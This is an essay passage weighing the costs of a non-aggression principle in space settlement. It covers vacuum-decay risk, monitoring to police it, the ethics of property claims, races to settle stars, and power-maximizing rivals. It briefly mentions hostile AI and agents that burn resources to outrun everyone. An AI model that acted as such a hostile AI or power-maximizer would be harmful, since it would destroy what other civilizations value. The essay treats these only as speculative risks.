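So far, nuclear weapons have not been very useful for extortion. In a 2013 study of more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found that states with nuclear weapons were no better than others at getting what they demanded. That same year, Matthew Kroenig found that the side with more warheads tended to prevail in crises between nuclear states. Neither study could include cases in which a weak state gave way before anyone threatened it. Still, states that refuse to practice nuclear extortion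 do not seem to have given up much.

An agent that keeps the non-aggression principle gives up only what it could have gained by making demands backed by threats of destruction. It loses little when its neighbors can retaliate, and more when they would give in.

### Dangers to a whole galaxy

Deterrence doesn't work on an agent that would welcome the destruction, or on one that causes it by accident. Jordan Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, argued in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025) that spreading through the galaxy would make such an agent almost inevitable. Stone thought the most likely motive was a wish to end suffering on a vast scale.

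Stone's list of dangers includes self-copying probes that attack every civilization they find, strange matter, and vacuum decay. Strange matter is a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the lowest energy state of space. If it began anywhere, it would spread at about the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A victim could not see it coming, and no shield or random change of course would help.

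Spreading out protects a civilization from most disasters, but Ord pointed out that it increases the risk from dangers like vacuum decay. Stone quotes him in the sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe* (2026), imagining 100 billion settled systems, which would face "100 billion centuries worth of this risk per century".

If each of N settlements independently has a chance p of causing the disaster in a century, then

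chance that at least one does = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is one in a billion, the combined chance per century is 0.1% for a million settlements and 63% for a billion. For a billion settlements to have an even chance of lasting a million years, p would have to be about 7 in 100 trillion.

Stone concluded that if such a disaster is possible, the chance that someone eventually causes it is effectively 100%. Whether it is possible matters a great deal, because the same laws of physics apply to every settlement. If there is a 60% chance that physics rules the disaster out, then no number of settlements can raise the total risk above 40%, and the risk in the first century is 25% instead of 63%. In the first essay, Stone guessed that self-replicating machines were certainly possible and had a 75% chance of being able to end a galactic civilization. In the sequel, Stone put the chance that any of these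 dangers is real and capable of ending one at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day.

Settlements may also be less independent than the formula assumes, which Stone considers one of the best reasons for optimism. Advanced civilizations might converge on similar moral views or all use similar AI systems. A system that would never trigger vacuum decay in one place would presumably not do so in a billion others. But if that system had a flaw, every settlement would share it.

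Several readers of the first essay replied that a technologically advanced civilization could find hostile self-replicating machines and destroy them before they became dangerous. In the sequel, Stone partly agrees, except where the machines have time to multiply in empty regions. *Space settlement and the time of perils* suggests that settlements could also protect themselves from harmful ideas or hostile AI by cutting off communication. But neither defense works against vacuum decay, so Stone's argument depends heavily on whether anyone could cause it.

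Stone first supported the argument with the broader claim that destruction always becomes easier than defense eventually. Stone's example was that nuclear weapons could destroy any country within an hour, although countries take centuries to build. But missiles can do this only because their targets are close and cannot move. The first essay also predicted that attackers would have the advantage in conflicts between star systems, while the sequel leans toward defenders. Stone could accept that defenders have the advantage against conquest and still fear vacuum decay, because even a civilization that could hold all its stars against an invader would have no protection from vacuum decay.

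Even vacuum decay might not destroy everything. *Destroying the universe*, an essay from 2026, models a civilization that spreads between galaxies while some of its members trigger decay behind it. If the settlers travel at very nearly the speed of light, those at the frontier outrun the destruction, and the share of galaxies that survives falls fairly slowly as triggers become more common. If they are somewhat slower, the destruction catches them and almost nothing survives.

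### How speculative vacuum decay is

According to the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, space may not be in its lowest energy state. Baer and Barger (2026), in *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium*, explain that whether it is depends on how physicists determine the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. If space can drop to a lower energy state, a process called vacuum decay, this should take far longer than the universe's present age to happen naturally. A future electron-positron collider could measure the top quark's mass much more precisely, but physicists would still have to assume that the theory holds at energies far beyond any they have tested.

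Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated what it would take to start vacuum decay deliberately. It would take only about 500 joules, enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by a meter. But that energy would have to be carried by about 1,000 Higgs bosons, the particles associated with the field that gives other particles their mass, all overlapping in a region billions of times smaller than a proton. A collision between a few particles almost never produces that arrangement, however energetic it is. Strumia also simulated electron beams with millions of times the energy of the beams in today's largest collider. They could trigger decay under favorable assumptions, but Strumia thought a fuller calculation was needed to establish whether this is possible.

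*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 105 experts, of whom 20 answered. Seven put the chance that the vacuum can decay at 10% or less, six at 50%, and seven at 70% or more. Eleven said that, if decay is possible, there is no chance that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger it, while five put the chance at 90% or higher.

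Four of those who saw no chance reasoned that it would already have happened naturally during the universe's long history. Strumia's work weakens this argument. Cosmic rays have collided at enormous energies, but only a few at a time, so the arrangement an engineer would aim for has never occurred in nature. The five at the other extreme reasoned that sufficiently advanced technology can do anything physics allows. That is also too strong, since, as one of Stone's readers pointed out, physicists can describe a black hole heavier than the observable universe, but nobody could gather enough matter to make one.

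Greenblatt, who gave the 80% estimate for defense in space, guessed in the same exchange under Carlsmith's talk that there is around a 40% chance that agents in our universe could cause something like vacuum decay. He based this on reports from the best-informed people he had heard from.

| Source | Chance that the vacuum can decay | Chance that technology could trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Stone and colleagues (averages) | 46% | About 9% |
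| *Destroying the universe* | About 90% | About 25% |
| Greenblatt | Not given | About 40% |

The 9% comes from multiplying the survey's two averages, which is only a rough guide when opinions are so divided. Respondents may also have leaned toward low answers, since some people who declined to take part feared that journalists would use the results to attack particle physics. *Destroying the universe* gives a higher figure mainly because it allows for unknown ways to trigger decay that a theory of quantum gravity might reveal. None of these numbers deserves much weight, but they are high enough that we cannot ignore the danger over millions of years.

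### Whether policing is aggression

If vacuum decay can be triggered, a civilization cannot defend itself once the decay starts, so it has to stop anyone from trying to trigger it. Stone listed six requirements for a system of government that could do this. It would have to spread at least as fast as settlers and resist every attempt to overthrow or evade it. It would need to know every way to cause disaster, watch for them all and be able to stop anyone who tried one. It would also have to work with any alien civilizations it met or extend itself into them. Stone remarked that three of these requirements basically describe God, and that the system has "very authoritarian vibes".

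The requirements are so extreme because the system must almost never fail. In the example of a billion settlements, someone causes a disaster once a century on average if nobody intervenes. A system that stopped 99% of attempts would reduce the risk from 63% to 1% per century, but it would still miss about 100 attempts in a million years. For the civilization to have an even chance of lasting that long, the system could miss no more than about one attempt in 14,000. It would also wrongly suspect some settlements. If it wrongly suspected one in a million each century, it would act against 1,000 innocent settlements for every guilty one.

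The non-aggression principle, read literally, forbids using force against any of these settlements, because none of them has attacked anyone. Also allowing force to stop an imminent attack would make very little difference. Help from a distant star would arrive far too late, so the police would have to be there already, watching people who had done nothing wrong.

There is a good argument that stopping someone from triggering vacuum decay is defense of others. If a man is about to light a fuse in a crowded building, we may restrain him to protect the people inside, even though he has not touched any of them. But this does not justify searching everyone who owns matches. A scientist running a dangerous experiment is a harder case, since she threatens everyone without meaning to. Nozick argued that we may forbid people to drive if their epilepsy makes it dangerous, but only if we compensate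 them for the disadvantage. A galactic police force could follow the same rule by shutting down a risky experiment and compensating its owners for what they lost.

How well policing fits the principle depends on what the police would do. One of Stone's proposals would limit how much any civilization may own and have a single enforcer strong enough to eliminate those that exceed the limit. This would mean attacking agents merely for growing, and Stone worried that such an enforcer would conflict deeply with free will. It could also become corrupt, or conquer everyone itself. Stone considered having neighbors enforce the limit together instead, but that would still mean using force against peaceful agents, and a few civilizations could pool their resources to get around the limit.

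A more modest proposal, which Stone took from Jacob Watts, is to build monitors into every settlement. They would look only for preparations to cause a disaster, delete all other data and alert others rather than use force. The search might be easier because the machines needed could be enormous. *Destroying the universe* estimates that an accelerator for one method of triggering decay would be about 25 times as long as the distance from the Earth to the Moon. Scientific American's *How to Avoid a Cosmic Catastrophe* imagines a still more powerful collider the size of the Oort cloud, the vast shell of comets around the Sun. Monitors could watch for machines this large without reading private messages, though better technology might make the machines smaller.

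False alarms would also do much less harm under this arrangement. Each of the 1,000 innocent settlements would have its accelerator switched off until inspectors arrived and lose some research time, whereas police who responded to alarms by destroying settlements would kill 1,000 innocent populations to stop one guilty one.

If a non-aggressor refuses to take part in any policing and vacuum decay follows, it doesn't lose its share to a rival, because everyone is destroyed. Counting only the share that restraint loses to rivals therefore leaves out what may be a total loss. Even while the policing works, the non-aggressor could lose influence, because whoever runs the system would have a presence in every settlement and might use that presence for other purposes. The non-aggressor can reduce this danger by helping to run the system and submitting to the same inspections as everyone else, neither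 of which requires attacking anyone.

Consent would remove much of the remaining conflict. Settlers could accept monitors before they leave, as passengers agree to a search before a flight, though their descendants will have made no such agreement. Some settlers would refuse, and keeping them at home by force would be coercion. It is reasonable to call this coercion defense of others if there is good evidence that the danger is real, the same rule binds everyone, and the monitors can stop only the dangerous machines. Destroying a society because it might someday build such a machine would be preventive war, which the principle rules out. Agreement is much easier to reach while all the settlers are still in one place. Once ships have left without monitors, a non-aggressor can only send faster ships after them to ask the settlers to accept monitoring.

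## The race for unclaimed territory

Speed matters even if every settler is peaceful. If nobody can take a fortified star system by force, whoever settles it first may keep it for good. A non-aggressor would then have little to fear from invasion, but it could still end up with almost nothing if others claimed the territory first.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. In the past, new weapons eventually ended every period of strong defense. At technological maturity there would be no new weapons to invent, so any advantage defense had then would last. Owners could still sell or give away star systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

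A first-come, first-served rule would give nearly everything to the groups that were most powerful when settlement began, and a government auction of the stars would give it to the richest. A planned division might be fairer, or it might make the planners' mistakes permanent. MacAskill thought settlement could begin soon after advanced AI arrives, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the galaxy at nearly the speed of light would probably take only as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours.

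### Outgrowing everyone without a fight

The race would begin in the solar system. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, asks whether a country could come to dominate all the others without aggression or breaking any international norm. One way would be to claim the rest of the sunlight and the material to collect it. That country would control more than 99.9% of all resources without changing any border on Earth.

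Davidson was unsure whether a country could do this without already being far ahead. If a country with 60% of world output could claim only 60% of the solar system, the others would keep their relative positions. But claiming resources could make a temporary lead permanent. A country might have 90% of world output for a few years because of better technology, and would normally lose that lead as others caught up. If it claimed 90% of the solar system during those years, it would keep its lead.

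A lead might also grow by itself. In Davidson's simplest model, a country's growth rate rises in proportion to its output:

output at time t = Y / (1 − kYt)

where Y is its starting output and k is a constant. Suppose two countries start with 60 and 40. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, the smaller has reached only 100, so the larger has 86% of the total. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%. The model leaves out trade and imitation, and Davidson found imitation the most convincing objection, since a country that is behind can copy inventions instead of making them. He concluded that the leader could probably outgrow the rest only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading.

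Catching up might be harder in space. In *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Jordan Stone considered a Dyson swarm whose collectors power the mining that supplies material for more collectors. Stone estimated that the first builder's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area after four years. If that builder had started with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. Stone thought the first builder might disguise the project as asteroid mining for a while. One reader replied that most of the technology doesn't exist yet and developing it would take a research effort bigger than Apollo, which nobody could hide.

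A country with a large lead in rockets could go further and stop others from reaching space. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep rivals out of space. Shooting down a rival's rockets would be an attack, unlike outgrowing the rival, so a non-aggressor in the lead would have to let others launch and would lose whatever they then claimed.

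A non-aggressor that has fallen behind faces a worse problem. Like Fearon's declining state, it has a last chance to fight before its rival becomes unbeatable, but its principle forbids it to do so. Davidson deliberately left military intervention out of his analysis, but intervention could matter a great deal, because a government that expects to lose its influence forever has little reason to wait.

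### Whether a claim can be an attack

The non-aggression principle lets an agent defend what it owns, so we can't tell who the aggressor is without knowing who owns what. Suppose a company puts a radio beacon on an asteroid, and a rival's machines start mining the far side. If the beacon made the whole asteroid the company's property, the rival is stealing and the company may drive it off. Otherwise, the company would be the aggressor if it drove the rival off.

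John Locke gave the best-known account of how people come to own things in his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He argued that a person acquires something unowned by working on it, at least where there is "enough, and as good" left for others. Locke compared this to drinking from a river, which harms nobody because the river keeps flowing. The first asteroid miners might also leave enough for others, but claims to the Sun or other stars might not, because there is only one Sun and a finite number of stars within reach.

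Nozick pointed out that a strict reading of Locke's proviso would rule out ownership of anything scarce. Nobody could claim the last free plot, because that would leave nothing for the next person. Nobody could claim the plot before it either, because that would leave others with no plot they could rightfully take, and the same reasoning runs back to the first claim. Nozick therefore proposed a weaker proviso, which allows a claim if it leaves nobody worse off than if the thing had stayed free for all to use. By this test, nobody may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. Nozick also asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

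Others hold that space already belongs to everyone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and forbids nations to claim territory there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 goes further and makes the Moon's resources a common heritage, but no major space power has ratified it. A 2015 American law lets citizens own what they extract from asteroids. MacAskill noted in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that it is still unclear which private uses of space would violate the 1967 treaty.

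Common ownership could mean that each party may take an equal share, as the philosopher Hillel Steiner has argued for natural resources in general. It could also mean that nobody may take anything until everyone agrees.

To compare these views, suppose two agents can reach 100 unclaimed star systems, and one of them, the rival, takes as many as it can. If nobody could own a system, each agent would get as much from sharing them as from owning 30, because people invest less in what they can't keep. The table shows how many systems the other agent loses by following each rule instead of claiming everything it can reach first.

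| Rule the agent follows | It could reach 80 first | It could reach 50 first | It could reach 20 first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim anything nobody holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave nobody worse off (Nozick) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Take no more than an equal share | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Claim nothing without everyone's consent | 80 | 50 | 20 |

In the second row, the rival has only 20 systems when the agent claims 80, so the agent owes it another 10. Locke's proviso fits the third row if we take "enough, and as good" to mean an equal share. An agent that is level with or behind its rival loses nothing by following any of the first three rules, even if the rival follows none of them. Waiting for consent is far more dangerous, because a rival that doesn't wait gets everything. An agent that believes in common ownership could reduce this danger by settling the systems and holding them in trust until there is an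 agreement.

These losses result from refusing aggression only if taking too much is a form of aggression. A probe that lands on an empty world attacks nobody, but an owner who enforces a claim to that world uses force against people who were free to go there the day before. Immanuel Kant argued that one person's decision can't by itself oblige everyone else to stay away. It seems reasonable to call landing peaceful, but to call it coercion when an owner drives others away from far more than a fair share. On this view, a non-aggressor gives up a good deal if it is well ahead and nothing if it is behind.

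Some claims harm others without touching their property. Stone pointed out that a latecomer could build collectors closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's. A finders-keepers rule might allow this, since nobody owns sunlight before catching it. But shading affects the outer collectors much as a blockade would, so a non-aggressor probably shouldn't do it.

Rules agreed in advance would settle many such disputes. MacAskill suggested requiring international approval for large claims, perhaps under an agreement that takes effect only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. A non-aggressor has good reason to support limits that bind everyone, because otherwise it would be alone in limiting itself.

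### Racing to the stars

In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) studied how two groups would compete for the universe if neither could seize what the other had claimed. He assumed that an owner could destroy its resources before an invader got them, so an invasion would always lose more than it gained. If each group can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources gets everything, because it sends the same kind of probes to the same places as its rival and gives each one more energy. A group that starts with 60% of the resources can therefore end up with nearly all the territory without attacking anyone.

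Suppose the richer group gives each probe 50% more energy, which raises its speed from 94.3% to 96.8% of light speed. If both groups launch at the same time, the richer one arrives first by the following margins:

| Destination | Lead |
|---|---|
| The nearest star | 6 weeks |
| A star 700 light-years away | 20 years |
| Andromeda | 70,000 years |

Six weeks is probably too little time to build defenses. Stone guessed that fights over a newly reached star system would strongly favor attackers for about 20 years, until the settlers had built a simple Dyson swarm. After that, the cost ratio would be about 5, and possibly as high as 20. The claims that MacAskill expected to last may therefore be easy to overturn near the Sun in their first years. A latecomer willing to attack can take a young settlement that a restrained one has to leave alone. Millions of light-years away, the first arrivals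 would have plenty of time to prepare.

The poorer group can still compete by concentrating on a few targets, though a richer group that finds out can do the same. It can also gather resources nearby before racing for distant targets. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group heads straight for a star 200 light-years away and arrives after 240 years. The poorer group would have taken about 360 years by going straight there, but it first collects resources from nearby space and arrives after 214 years.

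Leaving at once is not always best, either. Over a billion light-years, waiting a year is worthwhile if it increases a probe's speed by a billionth of the speed of light. But a civilization that delays to think carefully about what to do with the universe may not get faster probes by waiting. Ord estimates in *The Precipice* that the expansion of space puts about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of reach each year, so a thousand years of thought would lose very little if there were no rivals. But if an equally fast rival from the same planet left immediately, it would reach every distant galaxy first.

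### Burning the cosmic commons

The economist Robin Hanson had earlier considered how such a race would change the racers. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagined ships he called seeds, each able to start a colony at a star. A colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. The first seed to land at a star owns it, and the model ignores differences in the cost of defending it. Faster and tougher seeds use more resources, and many seeds die on the way. On average, a colony produces

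new colonies = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources it has gathered after setting up its launcher, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive.

Suppose a colony has 1,000 units of resources and one seed in ten survives. It can choose among three types of seed:

| Type of seed | Cost | Seeds launched | New colonies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
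| Faster | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Fastest | 100 | 10 | 1 |

Colonists who choose slow seeds have the most descendants at first, but they soon fall behind. If colonists at the front are still multiplying, some of their descendants can give up part of that growth for more speed and pull ahead. Others can then overtake them in the same way. The process stops when nobody can go faster without dying out. At that point, each colony at the front uses all the resources it has gathered to found, on average, a single successor.

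Colonies use some of their resources to make seeds tougher. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion would survive a flight, halving the danger per light-year would raise that to one in a million. A colony would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make the tougher seed.

Colonists who fall behind but keep their ancestors' values hurry to catch up instead of building lasting societies. They use up whatever helps them move quickly and ignore resources that take too long to exploit. Hanson compared this to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

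The model doesn't include fighting, so an agent that refuses aggression can race as hard as any other. Agents lose this race because they want something besides speed. So if defense is strong, most of their losses don't come from refusing aggression.

Hanson's result requires settlers with varied values, little coordination and enough generations for selection to work. Wei Dai suggested in 1998 that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between competing regions. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to find out. His *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) made the settlers' behavior depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

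Sandberg was more optimistic about waste. Probes that fly directly between galaxies would go through few generations, so selection would have less time to work. They would also use little of what they reach. He calculated that converting the mass of one solar system to energy could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96% of light speed. He still wanted ground rules before settlers lost contact with one another, because early conflicts could waste resources that would be far more useful in the distant future.

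### Rivals who won't slow down

Most civilizations racing for unclaimed territory would prefer to stop. Suppose one wants to fill galaxies with happy people and another wants to fill them with paperclips. Burning a galaxy to travel 1% faster destroys what both are racing for, so both would gain from agreeing to slow down. Carlsmith pointed out that a power-maximizer has no such reason to agree, because all it wants is to grow and consume resources. The others could try to bribe it, but they would have to offer resources, which it would burn.

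A civilization that refuses aggression can decline to build power-maximizing agents and persuade others not to build them, but its principles forbid it from destroying one that already exists and has attacked nobody. An unscrupulous civilization could destroy such an agent while it was still weak. In a universe that favors defense, this difference may be the greatest disadvantage of refusing aggression.

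The remaining option is for a patient civilization to travel as fast as a power-maximizer until it reaches the most distant galaxies, and only then turn to other goals. This applies the strategy-stealing assumption to settlement. Instructions to do so would add almost nothing to a probe's weight. The civilization would lose the resources it burned on the way, but it would keep those of the last galaxies it reached, since it would have nowhere left to race to.

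But a patient civilization has to match its rival's speed very closely. Suppose two civilizations start 100 light-years apart at the same time, everything they can reach lies within 15 billion light-years, and each keeps whatever it reaches first. If we ignore the expansion of space during the trip, the slower one ends up inside a sphere with a radius of about

distance between them / (2 × fraction by which it is slower)

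| How much slower | Radius of the sphere | Share of everything in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5,000 light-years | Almost nothing |
| One part in a million | 50 million light-years | Almost nothing |
| One part in a billion | 50 billion light-years | 44% |

In the last row, the sphere extends far beyond anything either side can reach, so the slower civilization gets nearly half. Sandberg's work gives some reason to expect the two sides to be closely matched in speed. Dust and radiation limit how fast a probe can safely travel, and once both sides reach that limit, more fuel gives neither an advantage. If using more resources always added a little speed, however, the patient civilization would have to waste as much as the power-maximizer or lose nearly everything.

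### Testing the 20% estimate

Greenblatt gives defense an 80% chance of winning and estimates a 20% loss to power-maximizers, which assumes that everything is lost if attack wins and nothing is lost if defense wins. The assumption that nothing is lost if defense wins depends on early settlers keeping what they reach and on speed giving little advantage.

If power-maximizers also win some of the territory by arriving first, then

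expected loss = 20% + 80% × share lost in the race

The loss is 28% if they take a tenth of what others would have had, 60% if they take half, and 92% if they take nine tenths. Attacks on young settlements would add to these losses. Another comment in the same discussion warned that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first.

The estimate may also be too pessimistic where attack has the advantage. In the earlier model of two equal agents, the restrained one still had 22% of the total at a cost ratio of 0.5. Carlsmith also thought that a world of power-maximizers might contain some good things, such as consciousness and knowledge, though he feared it could be very bad. The expected loss could therefore range from somewhat less than 20% of the future's value to most of it. The size of the loss may depend more on whether every racer reaches the same top speed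 than on the exact odds that defense wins.

### Atrocities behind strong defenses

Strong defenses also protect owners who do terrible things. Stone argued that if billions of independent civilizations spread through the galaxy, some would almost certainly use the power of a whole star to run digital minds in torment. On Earth, foreign armies have ended some of the worst atrocities. Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in 1979, and Allied troops liberated the Nazi camps.

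The non-aggression principle arguably permits a rescue, because the rulers have already attacked their victims. Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* defends military intervention to stop massacres. But if attackers need five times the defender's resources, rulers who devote their entire star system to defense can hold off any attack that uses less than five systems' worth. A hundred neighbors could overcome them if each gave 5% of what it had, or 20% if attackers needed 20 times the defender's resources. If the neighbors lived 100 light-years away, however, they would learn of the atrocity a century late, and their ships would take at least another century to arrive. The rulers could also threaten to kill their victims if anyone approached.

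The strong defenses that make restraint viable also have a moral drawback, which is that they make it hard to rescue the victims of an abusive civilization. Restraint itself isn't the obstacle, since an aggressive civilization would find a rescue just as hard. Weaker defenses would make it easier to free the victims, but also to conquer peaceful societies, and the strongest civilization might be the abuser.

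The atrocity might not end from within, either. Tyrannies on Earth have often ended when the ruler died or the people rebelled. MacAskill argued that advanced technology could prevent both, since rulers might live indefinitely and design subjects who approve of them. An atrocity that outsiders couldn't stop could then last as long as the regime had energy.

Outsiders could still refuse to trade with the abuser, pay it to stop, or offer refuge to anyone who managed to leave. Payment might work on a ruler who wanted resources more than cruelty. But if civilizations were known to pay, others would have a reason to start atrocities so that they could be paid to stop.
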